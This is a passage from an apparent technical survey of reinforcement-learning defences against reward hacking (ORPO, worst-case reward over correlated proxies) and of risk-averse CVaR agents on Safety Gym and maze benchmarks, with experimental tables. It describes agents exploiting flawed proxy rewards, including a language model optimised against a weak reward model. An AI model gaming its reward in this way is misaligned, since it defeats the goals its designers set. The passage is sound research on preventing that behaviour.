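In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL's average score was 23.9, against 1.7 for the best baseline. For both Boxing and TrashBot, Javed and colleagues report results for the best of several values of λ. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ this way.

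These tasks also don't test the main objection, which is that every candidate reward may omit something the designers care about. Every TrashBot candidate was a weighted sum of three features: being in grey, being in white and picking up trash. These features are enough to express what the designers wanted. If the robot were also supposed to avoid a power cable, no candidate would include a penalty for crossing it, and PG-BROIL would have no incentive to go around it.

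### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

Some methods use disagreement between estimates as a warning sign instead of listing candidate rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and collects several ratings of each reward from simulated annotators. The agent gives the reward less weight where the networks or the annotators disagree. Singha reports that this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in gridworlds.

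The method explicitly assumes that the average size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the disagreement. This is plausible for rewards that people find ambiguous or that the agent has rarely seen, but much less plausible for a consistent error like the lagoon in the boat racing game. With more data, the networks' estimates of the lagoon's value would converge, so the discount would shrink just as the agent became better at exploiting the lagoon.

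### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

A designer may be unable to list candidate reward functions but still believe that the proxy is roughly right in ordinary use. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) makes this belief precise using a reference policy, such as one that copies human behaviour. The proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if their correlation is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

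Laidlaw and colleagues propose occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), which maximises the proxy return minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The penalty is proportional to √χ², where χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. A pair that the reference visits with frequency m and the new policy visits with frequency n adds (n − m)²/m to χ². Raising a pair's frequency from 1% to 20% adds 3.61, but raising it from 20% to 39% adds only 0.18, so the penalty is heaviest for behaviour that the reference rarely shows. With this penalty, agents did better on the hidden true reward in all tested environments. The more common penalty compares only the policies' action probabilities, and Laidlaw and colleagues found it hard to tune in some environments.

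ORPO still optimises one proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead maximise the return under the worst reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy. This worst-case method needs no probabilities for the rewards.

The set of possible rewards is infinite, but the worst one has a simple formula. Liu and colleagues derive it with Lagrange multipliers. A shorter route gives the same answer:

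1. Rescale all rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Every reward in the set then equals r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × N, where N is some other reward, uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy.
2. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward. Its average true reward is rP + √(1 − r²) × (its average of N).
3. The worst N is low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts its average at −√(χ² − P²). The P² appears because N can't punish the part of the change that simply follows the proxy.

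The worst-case reward is therefore:

rP − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − P²)

Suppose r = 0.7 and P = 2, so the policy's average proxy reward is two standard deviations above the reference's. If χ² = 5, the worst case is 1.4 − 0.71 = 0.69, so the policy beats the reference under every reward in the set. If the policy had to move further from the reference to reach the same P, with χ² = 20, the worst case is 1.4 − 2.86 = −1.46, so the improvement might not be real.

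This formula also guarantees that, if the true reward is in the set, the policy's true improvement over the reference policy is at least the worst-case value. The guarantee holds only if the policy is restricted to state-action pairs that the reference policy visits with positive frequency. A correlation under the reference policy doesn't limit rewards elsewhere, so an unvisited pair could be arbitrarily bad. The main objection therefore still applies in a different form, because although the designer no longer has to imagine each possible error, the protection doesn't extend to pairs the reference policy never visits. Like a quantilizer, the method can be only as safe as the reference policy.

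### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO in five environments from earlier work on reward hacking. In Traffic, self-driving cars merge onto a highway. In Pandemic, the agent sets lockdown rules, and in Glucose it gives insulin to a simulated patient. Tomato is a version of the tomato-watering gridworld. In the fifth, a language model writes responses to prompts, with a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.

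The table shows average rewards in standard deviations, with the reference policy at 0.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | Omits political cost | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
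| Glucose | Measures cost instead of health risk | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | Adds a bonus for one location | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | Comes from a weak reward model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min method has a better worst-case return than ORPO in all five environments, and the gap is very large in Traffic and Pandemic. Results on the true reward are mixed. ORPO did better in Traffic, Tomato and the language model task, but in Pandemic it scored below the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking. The comparison also favours ORPO somewhat, because its penalty was tuned on the true reward. Liu and colleagues say they chose r by the worst-case return, which a designer can estimate without seeing the true reward.

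All the worst-case values are negative, however, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement in any of the five environments, although the true rewards did improve. An agent that copied the reference policy would have a worst case of 0 and beat every policy in the table on this measure. The max-min optimum must therefore be at least 0, so evidently either training failed to find it or the estimates of how often each policy visits each pair were poor.

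The worst-case figures also leave out state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited. In Traffic, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time on such pairs and the max-min policy spent none. In Pandemic and Glucose, the network used to detect them found none for any method, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare ones.

Max-min performance depends heavily on the choice of r. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies with nine values of r in every environment except the language model task. By their figures, these policies beat the reference policy on true reward in only 13 of 36 settings. In Traffic, they did so only at r = 0.3 and r = 0.4. ORPO beat the reference in 15 of 36 matching settings, although its settings covered only a narrow range of penalties.

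A variant of the method shows that a policy can be safe against every reward the agent considers but unsafe once the set includes a missing feature of the true reward. The variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many strange rewards and lets the agent be less cautious. In Pandemic, this raised the true reward from 1.3 to 3.7. The worst case over weighted sums of the proxy's own features was 0.65, which is better than the reference policy. But the proxy has no feature for political cost, which is part of the true reward. When Liu and colleagues added that feature to the evaluation, the worst case fell to −0.17, and in Traffic, adding the missing feature lowered it from 0.20 to −0.12.

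Averaging several reward models didn't solve the problem either. In the language model task, Liu and colleagues trained five copies of the small reward model with different random seeds and used their mean as the proxy. The raw true reward rose from 15.97 for the reference policy to 16.12, compared with 16.32 for max-min and 16.51 for ORPO. The five copies learned from the same data and started from the same small model, so they probably made many of the same errors.

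Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r by obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's actions. This would give a measured value with a confidence interval instead of a guess. But the sample would contain only situations the reference policy reaches, so a proxy could correlate highly with the true reward in the sample and still be badly wrong about an exploit the reference policy never uses.

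## Do Safety Gym and its successors separate risk-averse agents from average maximisers?

Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX clearly distinguish agents that have a cost limit from agents that ignore cost, but that doesn't mean they distinguish risk-averse agents from average maximisers. An agent can keep its average cost under a limit without giving extra weight to its worst episodes.

### Three comparisons

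Experiments on these suites can compare three pairs of agents, and it is easy to take evidence about one pair as evidence about another:

- agents with a cost limit and agents without one;
- agents that limit the CVaR of cost and agents that limit average cost;
- agents that maximise the CVaR of return and agents that maximise average return.

Suppose a robot can choose among three policies and the cost limit is 25. Each policy earns the same return in every episode.

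| Policy | Return | Cost per episode | Average cost | CVaR of cost at α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 10 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Erratic | 12 | 15 (90%), 115 (10%) | 25 | 115 |
| Reckless | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

An agent without a cost limit picks the reckless policy. An agent that limits average cost picks the erratic policy because it has a higher return than the steady policy at the same average cost, even though its cost exceeds 100 in a tenth of episodes. An agent that limits the CVaR of cost picks the steady policy.

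An agent that maximises the CVaR of return picks the reckless policy, just as an average maximiser does. The suites keep cost separate from reward, so hazards don't lower the agent's return unless they also slow it down.

An experimenter can change this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. With a penalty of 0.05, the reckless policy still returns 17 in every episode, so both agents choose it. With a penalty of 0.3, the average returns are 2.5 for steady, 4.5 for erratic and 2 for reckless, so the average maximiser picks erratic. But erratic returns −22.5 in its worst tenth of episodes, so a CVaR agent at α = 0.1 picks steady. Whether the two agents behave differently therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which the suites leave to the user.

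### How often the agents incur cost

A robot in Safety Gym can drive through a hazard. This adds to its cost but does not end the episode, so the total cost of a 1,000-step episode can be anywhere from 0 to 1,000.

Agents that ignore cost incur it routinely. In the learning curves of Ray and colleagues, these agents average tens of unsafe steps per episode in the easier tasks and roughly 200 in some of the harder ones. The pattern is the same in CRAX, where Tomilin and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each step above the speed limit in the Level 1 Velocity task. Plain PPO's average cost of 1,153 on that task means that the robot broke the limit on more than half of its steps.

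In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how cost varies between episodes. In one experiment, they trained an agent with a small fixed penalty on cost in PointGoal1, the Level 1 Goal task for the Point robot, and varied the number of hazards. They then ran each final policy for 100 episodes.

| Hazards | Average return | Episodes within the limit of 25 | CVaR of cost at α = 0.1 |
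| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With one hazard, the ten episodes over the limit had an average cost of only 41. With eight hazards, two thirds of the episodes were over the limit. The run with two hazards came closest to a rare catastrophe, with six episodes over the limit at an average cost of at least 177, but that agent had a negative return, so it hadn't learned the task. Each number of hazards had only one training run, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a competent agent's violations in this task are either frequent or mild.

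Hazards that the robot can see are poorly suited to separating risk-averse agents from average maximisers. When the probability p of a loss K is greater than α, a detour that reduces return by d separates the agents only if pK < d < K. A robot that drives through a visible hazard will almost certainly incur the loss, so p is close to 1 and the range between pK and K is very narrow. With moving obstacles, the outcome depends more on chance, because the robot may misjudge where they will be.

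### Where the randomness comes from

*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) lists three possible sources of randomness in an agent's results: the starting state, noise in the transitions and random choices by the policy. In the navigation tasks, the starting state matters most. The layout changes every episode, and a new goal appears at a random place each time the robot reaches one. The physics simulator is deterministic, and an evaluator can remove the policy's randomness by always using its mean action.

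The robot also has sensors that detect much of the layout before it moves. If it could see everything, including all the future goals, the best average maximiser would earn the highest possible return in each layout, and so would also maximise CVaR at every α. The randomness that the robot can see therefore gives a CVaR agent no reason to behave differently from an average maximiser. But real agents see only part of the layout and don't know where the next goal will appear, so some conflict between the average and the tail may remain.

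Cost limits are different, because an agent with a limit on average cost can concentrate its cost in the layouts where entering hazards earns the most extra reward. If hazards surround the goals in one layout out of ten, the agent could spend 200 steps in hazards there and none elsewhere. Its average cost would be 20, within the limit, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 200, so a limit of 25 on CVaR would rule this policy out. The suites can therefore, in principle, separate agents with a limit on average cost from agents with a limit on CVaR, even when the robot sees the whole layout.

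### Pessimistic agents in six environments

Markowitz and colleagues tested risk aversion over returns in the six Level 2 Safety Gym environments for the Point and Car robots. They subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step: 0.075 in Goal, 0.05 in Button and 0.025 in Push. The return therefore included the cost, which this comparison requires.

The method ranks 30 complete episodes by return before each update, then weights them in one of three ways. The pessimistic version gives more weight to bad episodes, the optimistic version gives more to good ones, and the third weights all episodes equally, as an average maximiser does. The pessimistic weighting is fairly mild. It gives the worst tenth of episodes about 22% of the total weight and the best tenth about 4%, whereas CVaR at α = 0.1 would give the worst tenth all of it.

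The table shows test results for three of the environments. Each score is an average of returns under one of the three weightings, and the bold figure is the best in its group.

| Environment | Training objective | Ordinary average | Pessimistic score | Optimistic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal2 | Average | 15.6 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| PointGoal2 | Pessimistic | **17.9** | **15.3** | **20.2** |
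| PointGoal2 | Optimistic | 11.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| CarButton2 | Average | 11.5 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| CarButton2 | Pessimistic | **16.7** | **12.2** | **20.7** |
| CarButton2 | Optimistic | 8.7 | 2.8 | 13.8 |
| PointPush2 | Average | 4.1 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| PointPush2 | Pessimistic | **9.3** | **6.6** | **11.8** |
| PointPush2 | Optimistic | 3.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

The pessimistic agent scores best on every measure, including the ordinary average and the optimistic score. If these environments separated the objectives and every agent had learned its own objective well, each agent would score best on its own measure, as Rigter and colleagues' planners did in the Autonomous Vehicle domain. By definition, no policy has a higher average return than the optimal average maximiser, so the agent trained on the average must have stopped well short of its optimum.

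So the experiment is good evidence that pessimistic weighting helps an agent learn, but not that the best policy here is different for a risk-averse agent. Markowitz and colleagues explain the result in terms of learning. They say pessimistic weighting keeps the policy more random for longer, which helps the agent explore, and keeps directing updates towards the situations the agent handles badly. They add that exploration can't explain everything, because FOCOPS agents behaved even more randomly and earned less.

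They also combined pessimistic weighting with a cost limit, set at half the cost incurred by a trained agent that ignored penalties. At the same cost levels, the pessimistic agents earned more reward than the other constrained agents in all six environments. The limit applied to average cost, so the result doesn't show whether the agents reduced the tail of the cost.

### Limiting the tail of the cost

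Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), from 2021, is the usual baseline for limiting the CVaR of cost. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience. For each state and action, WCSAC estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost still to come. It then treats that cost as normally distributed, which makes the CVaR easy to calculate:

CVaR_α = μ + kσ

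At α = 0.1, k is about 1.75, so the agent strongly avoids actions with uncertain costs. At α = 0.9, k is about 0.2, so the agent behaves almost like one that considers only average cost.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) used WCSAC as a baseline in a Safety Gym environment called StaticEnv. It set α to 0.9, which is nearly risk-neutral, because that version had performed best on both reward and cost. This makes StaticEnv a poor environment for testing whether risk aversion helps.

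Caution can also stop an agent from learning. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, ran WCSAC in a version of the Guarded Maze. When the guard appeared rarely enough, a risk-neutral agent took the short path, while WCSAC took neither and never reached the goal. They suggest that WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long path and explored too little to correct the mistake. The two agents behaved differently, but WCSAC hadn't found the policy its objective favours.

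Some papers train agents on tail risk but report average results. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) constrains the CVaR of cost, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that its main Safety-Gymnasium results give average cost per episode. Those results therefore don't show whether the method improved the tail. McCarthy and colleagues reported CVaR after training, at α = 0.5 and 0.25, on modified Goal and Button tasks with 400 steps and a limit of 10.

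*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of episodes within the cost limit during the last fifth of training. Its method, also called SteinGate, compares the recent distribution of costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. If the two differ too much, the agent switches from pursuing reward to reducing cost. The baselines include CPO and EVO, from *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which fits a statistical model of extreme values to the largest costs.

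| Task | Method | Episodes within the limit | Return in those episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 25.8% | 19.2 |
| PointGoal1 | EVO | 98.8% | 3.7 |
| PointGoal1 | SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.8 |
| PointCircle1 | CPO | 77.5% | 47.2 |
| PointCircle1 | EVO | 99.0% | 44.3 |
| PointCircle1 | SteinGate | 99.2% | 46.2 |

In PointCircle1, SteinGate raised the share of compliant episodes from 78% to 99% and lost only about 2% of the return in those episodes. In PointGoal1, it lost about half. It isn't clear that controlling tail risk caused these large differences in behaviour. Chemingui and colleagues note that CPO often exceeded its own limit on average cost, and the other two methods in the table were much stricter overall.

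The share of compliant episodes also doesn't measure how far the others exceeded the limit. SteinGate deliberately ignores this by capping each episode's cost at the limit, so costs of 26 and 900 count the same, although CVaR would treat them very differently.

### Changing only the attitude to risk

Tetteh and Fleming provide the cleanest comparison of agents that penalise the tail of the cost with agents that penalise its average. Their algorithm, OQ-SAC, predicts a distribution of future costs and penalises the average of the worst quarter. They also trained a version that penalises the average of the whole distribution, with the same settings except that OQ-SAC trained for half as long on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah and Hopper are running robots with a speed limit, and the cost is 1 for each time step above it.

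| Method | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah CVaR of cost | Hopper return | Hopper CVaR of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OQ-SAC, worst quarter | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC, average | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 2,756 | 0 | 1,016 | 179.8 |
| SAC with a limit on average cost | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |

The version of OQ-SAC that considers only average cost controls the tail just as well, probably because the penalty is so large. In HalfCheetah, the agent loses 25 points for each expected unit of cost but earns only about 3 points per step, so speeding lowers even its average return. In terms of the separation condition, the detour gives up so little reward that both agents take it. WCSAC, which explicitly penalises the tail, did much worse in Hopper than the average-cost version of OQ-SAC.

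A stricter limit on average cost can have a similar effect. CVaR is never lower than the average, so an agent that keeps its CVaR below 25 also keeps its average below 25, usually by a wide margin. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC with lower limits on average cost, and limits of 10 for HalfCheetah and 5 for Hopper produced policies whose CVaR was within 25. These were single training runs, and the HalfCheetah policy returned only 1,693. Still, a low CVaR is not enough to show that an agent was averse to tail risk.

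### The case for varied layouts

One argument for the suites is that their random layouts produce a real tail in the cost, even without special rare events. Markowitz and colleagues chose Safety Gym partly because its random goals and obstacles make outcomes vary. Tetteh and Fleming's measurements support this. Their tests always used the policy's mean action, so the variation in these navigation results came from the layouts and goals. The table shows averages over one to four training runs.

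| Task | Algorithm | Return | Average cost | CVaR of cost at α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
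| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit of 25. Most of these agents also exceed the limit on average, which explains part of the excess. But average cost does not fully reflect tail cost. In PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian have similar average costs, but PPO-Lagrangian's tail cost is twice as high. CPO is the only agent in the table with an average cost below 25, yet its tail cost is higher than TRPO-Lagrangian's.

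In some cases nearly all the cost falls in a few episodes. Since costs can't be negative, CVaR at α = 0.1 can be at most ten times the average, and it reaches that maximum only when the worst tenth of episodes contains all the cost. In PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box past hazards, OQ-SAC had an average cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204, a ratio of ten allowing for rounding. This agent would pass a test of average cost, although the worst tenth of its episodes averaged eight times the limit.

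The suites therefore do contain a cost tail, as their defenders say, and this is a good reason to report it. But they can only separate risk-averse agents from average maximisers if a policy with a better average has a worse tail, and these results don't show such a case. In PointGoal1, the three agents with the highest returns have the three smallest tails, and the OQ-SAC agent in PointPush1 had a return of about zero. Many of the worst tails come from agents that were bad at the task, and fixing those failures would improve the average too.

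Tetteh and Fleming tried to reduce tail costs in PointGoal1 with four kinds of stronger constraint, including one that estimated the CVaR of cost for each state and action. As they strengthened the constraints, returns fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. None of the 17 policies they plotted had a CVaR of 25 or less. A robot that never moved would presumably incur almost no cost, so the agents with near-zero returns had not found even that simple solution. Until some agent learns to control tail costs in these tasks, nobody can measure how much average return it would have to give up.

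A small change to Safety Gym could separate the two kinds of agent. Its environment builder lets users choose which kinds of object the robot's sensors detect, so an experimenter could add an undetectable hazard to a short route in 1% of episodes, with a 100-point penalty for entering it. If taking a longer route lowered the return by between 1 and 20 points, an average maximiser would take the short route and a CVaR agent at α = 0.05 would take the longer one, as in the simple shortcut example.

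## When a risk-averse agent behaves like an average maximiser

A risk-averse agent may behave like an average maximiser, or learn nothing useful, even where the best average and the best tail conflict. The same policy may be optimal for both objectives in the environment, the learner may have failed to find the best policy for its objective, or the experimenter may have trained it on one risk measure and scored it on another. The final scores alone often don't show which of these happened.

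### The CVaR policy gradient

A policy gradient method adjusts the parameters θ of a policy so that actions from good episodes become more likely. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the standard version for CVaR, which they call GCVaR. Each update has four steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy.
2. Find q, the α-quantile of their returns.
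3. Discard every episode that returned more than q.
4. Move θ in the direction (1/αN) Σ (Rᵢ − q) ∇ log π(episode i), summed over the remaining episodes.

Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and ∇ log π(episode i) is the direction that makes the actions in that episode more likely. Since Rᵢ − q is never positive, the update pushes the policy away from the actions in each remaining episode, with the worst episodes weighted most heavily. The method never directly reinforces a good episode. With N = 400 and α = 0.05, it learns from at most 20 of the 400 episodes.

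Suppose that 100 of the 400 episodes return exactly −32 and the rest return more. The worst 20 all return −32, so q = −32. The 100 bad episodes then have Rᵢ − q = 0, and step 3 has discarded the other 300, so the update is zero. The policy doesn't change, and the next batch looks much the same. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success", because the agent can't learn from the other 300 episodes even if it did well in them.

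The problem lies in the objective as well as in the sampling. If a quarter of episodes share the lowest return, a slight change to the policy leaves the worst 5% of returns unchanged, so the true CVaR stays the same and its gradient is zero.

Greenberg and colleagues also bound the chance of escape. Let β be the fraction of episodes that share the lowest return (this β has nothing to do with entropic risk). If β is greater than α, the probability that the agent gets off the plateau within n updates is at most:

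n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

To escape, the agent needs a batch in which fewer than about αN episodes have the lowest return. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample proportion differs from its expected value, limits the chance of this to exp(−2N(β − α)²) per batch. The policy doesn't change until this happens, so the chance is the same at every update, and multiplying by n gives the bound.

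With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, a batch would need to have only about 20 such episodes when 100 are expected. Even over a million updates, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. Larger batches make the bound smaller, so collecting more data per update doesn't help. But at β = 0.1 the bound exceeds 1 after eight updates, so the theorem gives no guarantee for narrow plateaus.

Flat tails like this are easy to create by accident. Any task with a fixed penalty per step and a time limit can give the same return to every episode that runs out of time. The usual convergence proofs for CVaR policy gradients assume continuous returns, so they do not cover flat tails.

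### What happened in the Guarded Maze

The Guarded Maze has a short route past a guard who sometimes demands a large payment. The total step penalty is capped at 32 points per episode, so every episode that reaches neither the guard nor the goal returns −32. Greenberg and colleagues trained GCVaR in this maze at α = 0.05, with 400 episodes per update.

At the start, about 70% of episodes took the short path and 10% the long one. GCVaR soon learned to avoid the guard, and around the 15th update the long path's share reached about 50%. No long-path episode was in the worst 5%, so none reached the optimiser. After about 10 updates, the worst 5% in most batches all returned −32 and the gradient was zero. The policy still drifted for a while because the optimiser carries over momentum from earlier updates, which had moved the policy away from the guard. In the 30th batch, about 90% of episodes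 returned −32.

The table gives test scores for GCVaR and other agents in the maze. QR-DQN, a distributional agent, predicts the quantiles of the return for each action.

| Agent | Average return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient, average return | 4 | −63 |
| QR-DQN, average return | 3 | −73 |
| GCVaR | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR when acting only | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR in training and acting | −32 | −32 |
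| CeSoR (the repaired method) | 2 | −7 |

In the maze, maximising the average and maximising CVaR favour different paths. The average maximisers took the short path, while CeSoR found a long path with a slightly lower average and a far better tail. GCVaR failed to reach the goal. Its CVaR of −32 still beats the average maximiser's −63, so an evaluator who compared only those two agents might conclude that risk-averse training had worked. The distributional agent trained on CVaR also failed to reach the goal, so the problem isn't limited to policy-gradient methods.

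### Two ablations and a repair

CeSoR, short for cross-entropy soft-risk, makes two changes to GCVaR. It starts training at a risk level of 1 and lowers the level linearly, reaching α after 80% of the updates, so the agent learns from nearly all its episodes early on. It also uses a sampler to make hard conditions more common in training, and reweights the episodes to correct for this. In the maze, the sampler controls how often the guard appears and how much it charges. The sampler has to learn which settings lower the agent's returns, and the agent never observes these settings.

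Greenberg and colleagues tested each change alone. With only the sampler, the agent was as blind to successful episodes as GCVaR. With only the gradual schedule, it learned from long-path episodes but settled on the short path. Early in training the short path is better, because the risk level is close to 1. By the average returns in the table, the long path's return is about 8 points lower than the short path's before any payment to the guard, and the average payment is 6.4. So the long path should become the better choice once the risk level falls below roughly three quarters, some 50 updates into the 250. But by the time the level was low enough for the agent to avoid the short path, it had stopped trying the long one.

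The schedule-only agent was trained on CVaR but behaved like an average maximiser, in an environment where the two objectives favour different paths. GCVaR also favoured the short path when it started from a trained average maximiser. CeSoR succeeded because its sampler made the guard's penalty high while the agent was still trying both paths.

In the Driving Game, with α = 0.01, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. It kept a larger gap behind the leading car, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare collisions that the average maximiser had. GCVaR, although trained on CVaR, scored worse on it than the average maximiser.

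In server allocation, GCVaR failed in a different way. It ran eight servers at all times, while CeSoR normally ran five and added more when demand surged. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 17% lower than GCVaR's and its average cost was 33% lower, so GCVaR's extra servers were mostly wasted, and an agent that looks this cautious may just have learned poorly.

The repair requires some control over the environment's conditions. A simulator usually allows this, but the sampler can't control when a real driver brakes.

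### The same optimal path at two risk levels

In *ACREL*, Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) computed reference policies before evaluating any learner. Their agent crosses a small grid to a goal, and the shortest route runs beside lava. The reward is −0.035 for each step, +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, and an episode ends after 40 steps. With probability p, the environment replaces the chosen action with a random one, which can push the agent into the lava.

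At p = 0.05, the average maximiser's best route runs along the lava. The best route for α = 0.04 and α = 0.01 is the same path, which keeps away from the lava. IQN-CVaR, a distributional agent, learned this path at α = 0.04 but failed at α = 0.01. Since the best route is the same at both levels, the difference must come from learning. A likely reason is that the agent at α = 0.01 ranks actions by the bottom 1% of its predicted returns, and it has little data about those returns.

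The paper's method, ACReL, trains an adversary alongside the agent. The adversary changes the transition probabilities within a budget of 1/α for the whole episode. The agent's policy at the equilibrium of this game is optimal for static CVaR. The agent and the adversary each optimise an ordinary average, so neither has to discard most of its episodes. At p = 0.05, ACReL learned the task at all the levels tested.

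The table shows how many of ten training runs failed at p = 0.1.

| Method | α = 1 | α = 0.04 | α = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACReL, 5 million steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IQN-CVaR, 5 million steps | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| IQN-CVaR, 10 million steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

IQN-CVaR failed in four runs at α = 1, where it is an average maximiser, so risk aversion can't explain all of its failures. The agent observes only its own coordinates and has to find the goal by chance. Longer training cut the failures at α = 0.01 from eight to three, which suggests that the agent needed more experience at that level.

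A "failure" here is a run in which the agent walks to a wall and waits there, for a return of −1.4. The count excludes agents that learned to jump straight into the lava, for a return of −1.07. If an agent has never found the goal, jumping is better than waiting, so an evaluator who counted falls into the lava would misread those runs as risk-seeking.

The reference policies may also be wrong. Godbout and colleagues computed them with a 2015 method that works backwards one step at a time. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) cites later work showing that static CVaR doesn't break down into a CVaR problem at each step when the policy itself has to be optimised. The grid is small enough that scoring a few candidate routes directly would show whether the reference paths are right.

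### CliffWalking has the opposite problem

Jonnalagadda and colleagues compared an entropic-risk agent (β = −0.01) with three CVaR agents (α = 0.1) in CliffWalking, a standard grid with a cliff between the start and the goal. The entropic agent stayed farthest from the cliff, while the CVaR agents kept no consistent distance from it. The environment explains this result better than a failure of the CVaR agents does.

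Transitions in CliffWalking are deterministic, as in the box-pushing gridworld, so a policy that always walks along the edge never falls. The shortest route is therefore optimal for an average maximiser, a CVaR agent and an entropic agent. In the usual grid, this route takes 13 steps, compared with 17 along the far wall.

| Agent | Steps, CliffWalking | Steps, Windy Gridworld |
| --- | --- | --- |
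| Entropic, β = −0.01 | 17.0 ± 1.63 | 17.97 ± 0.86 |
| Entropic, β = 0 (average maximiser) | 15.45 ± 0.74 | 18.12 ± 1.70 |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 (risk-seeking) | 15.0 ± 0.0 | 17.25 ± 1.30 |
| CVaR-PG | 14.5 ± 1.02 | 17.40 ± 2.35 |
| D4PG-CVaR | 14.2 ± 1.6 | 19.76 ± 1.73 |
| SDPG-CVaR | 16.72 ± 6.64 | 20.00 ± 1.94 |

Two of the CVaR agents came closest to the optimal path length. Walking near the cliff is dangerous only while an agent still takes random actions, so staying far from it may help during training but isn't part of the best final policy. The published score is path length, which doesn't measure the tail of the return.

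The entropic agent's wide margin may not come from risk aversion either. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that once the agent accurately predicts its next state, its value estimates match those of an average maximiser with the reward βr − γH, where H is the entropy (unpredictability) of the next state. The agent then divides by β to return to ordinary units, so at β = −0.01 the reward becomes r + 100γH, which includes a large bonus for unpredictability. At β = 0.01 the bonus becomes a penalty. In a deterministic grid, only the agent's own random actions can make the next state unpredictable. This would fit the CliffWalking results, where, among the entropic agents, path length varies most at β = −0.01 and not at all at β = 0.01.

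Windy Gridworld adds a random crosswind, so risk aversion could matter there. Two of the three CVaR agents took the longest routes on average. This would be sensible if it shortened their worst episodes, but the study reports only averages and their variation between training runs.

### Learning from the discarded episodes

Luo and Delage reproduced the flat-tail problem in an adapted maze. Each step gives a reward of −1 and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so runs that never reach the goal can all end with the same low return. The short route crosses a cell whose reward is drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 30. An average maximiser crosses this cell, while a CVaR agent at α = 0.1 should accept a detour of up to about 50 steps to avoid it. The ordinary CVaR policy gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. It also had little data, because the worst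 tenth of a 20-episode batch is only two episodes.

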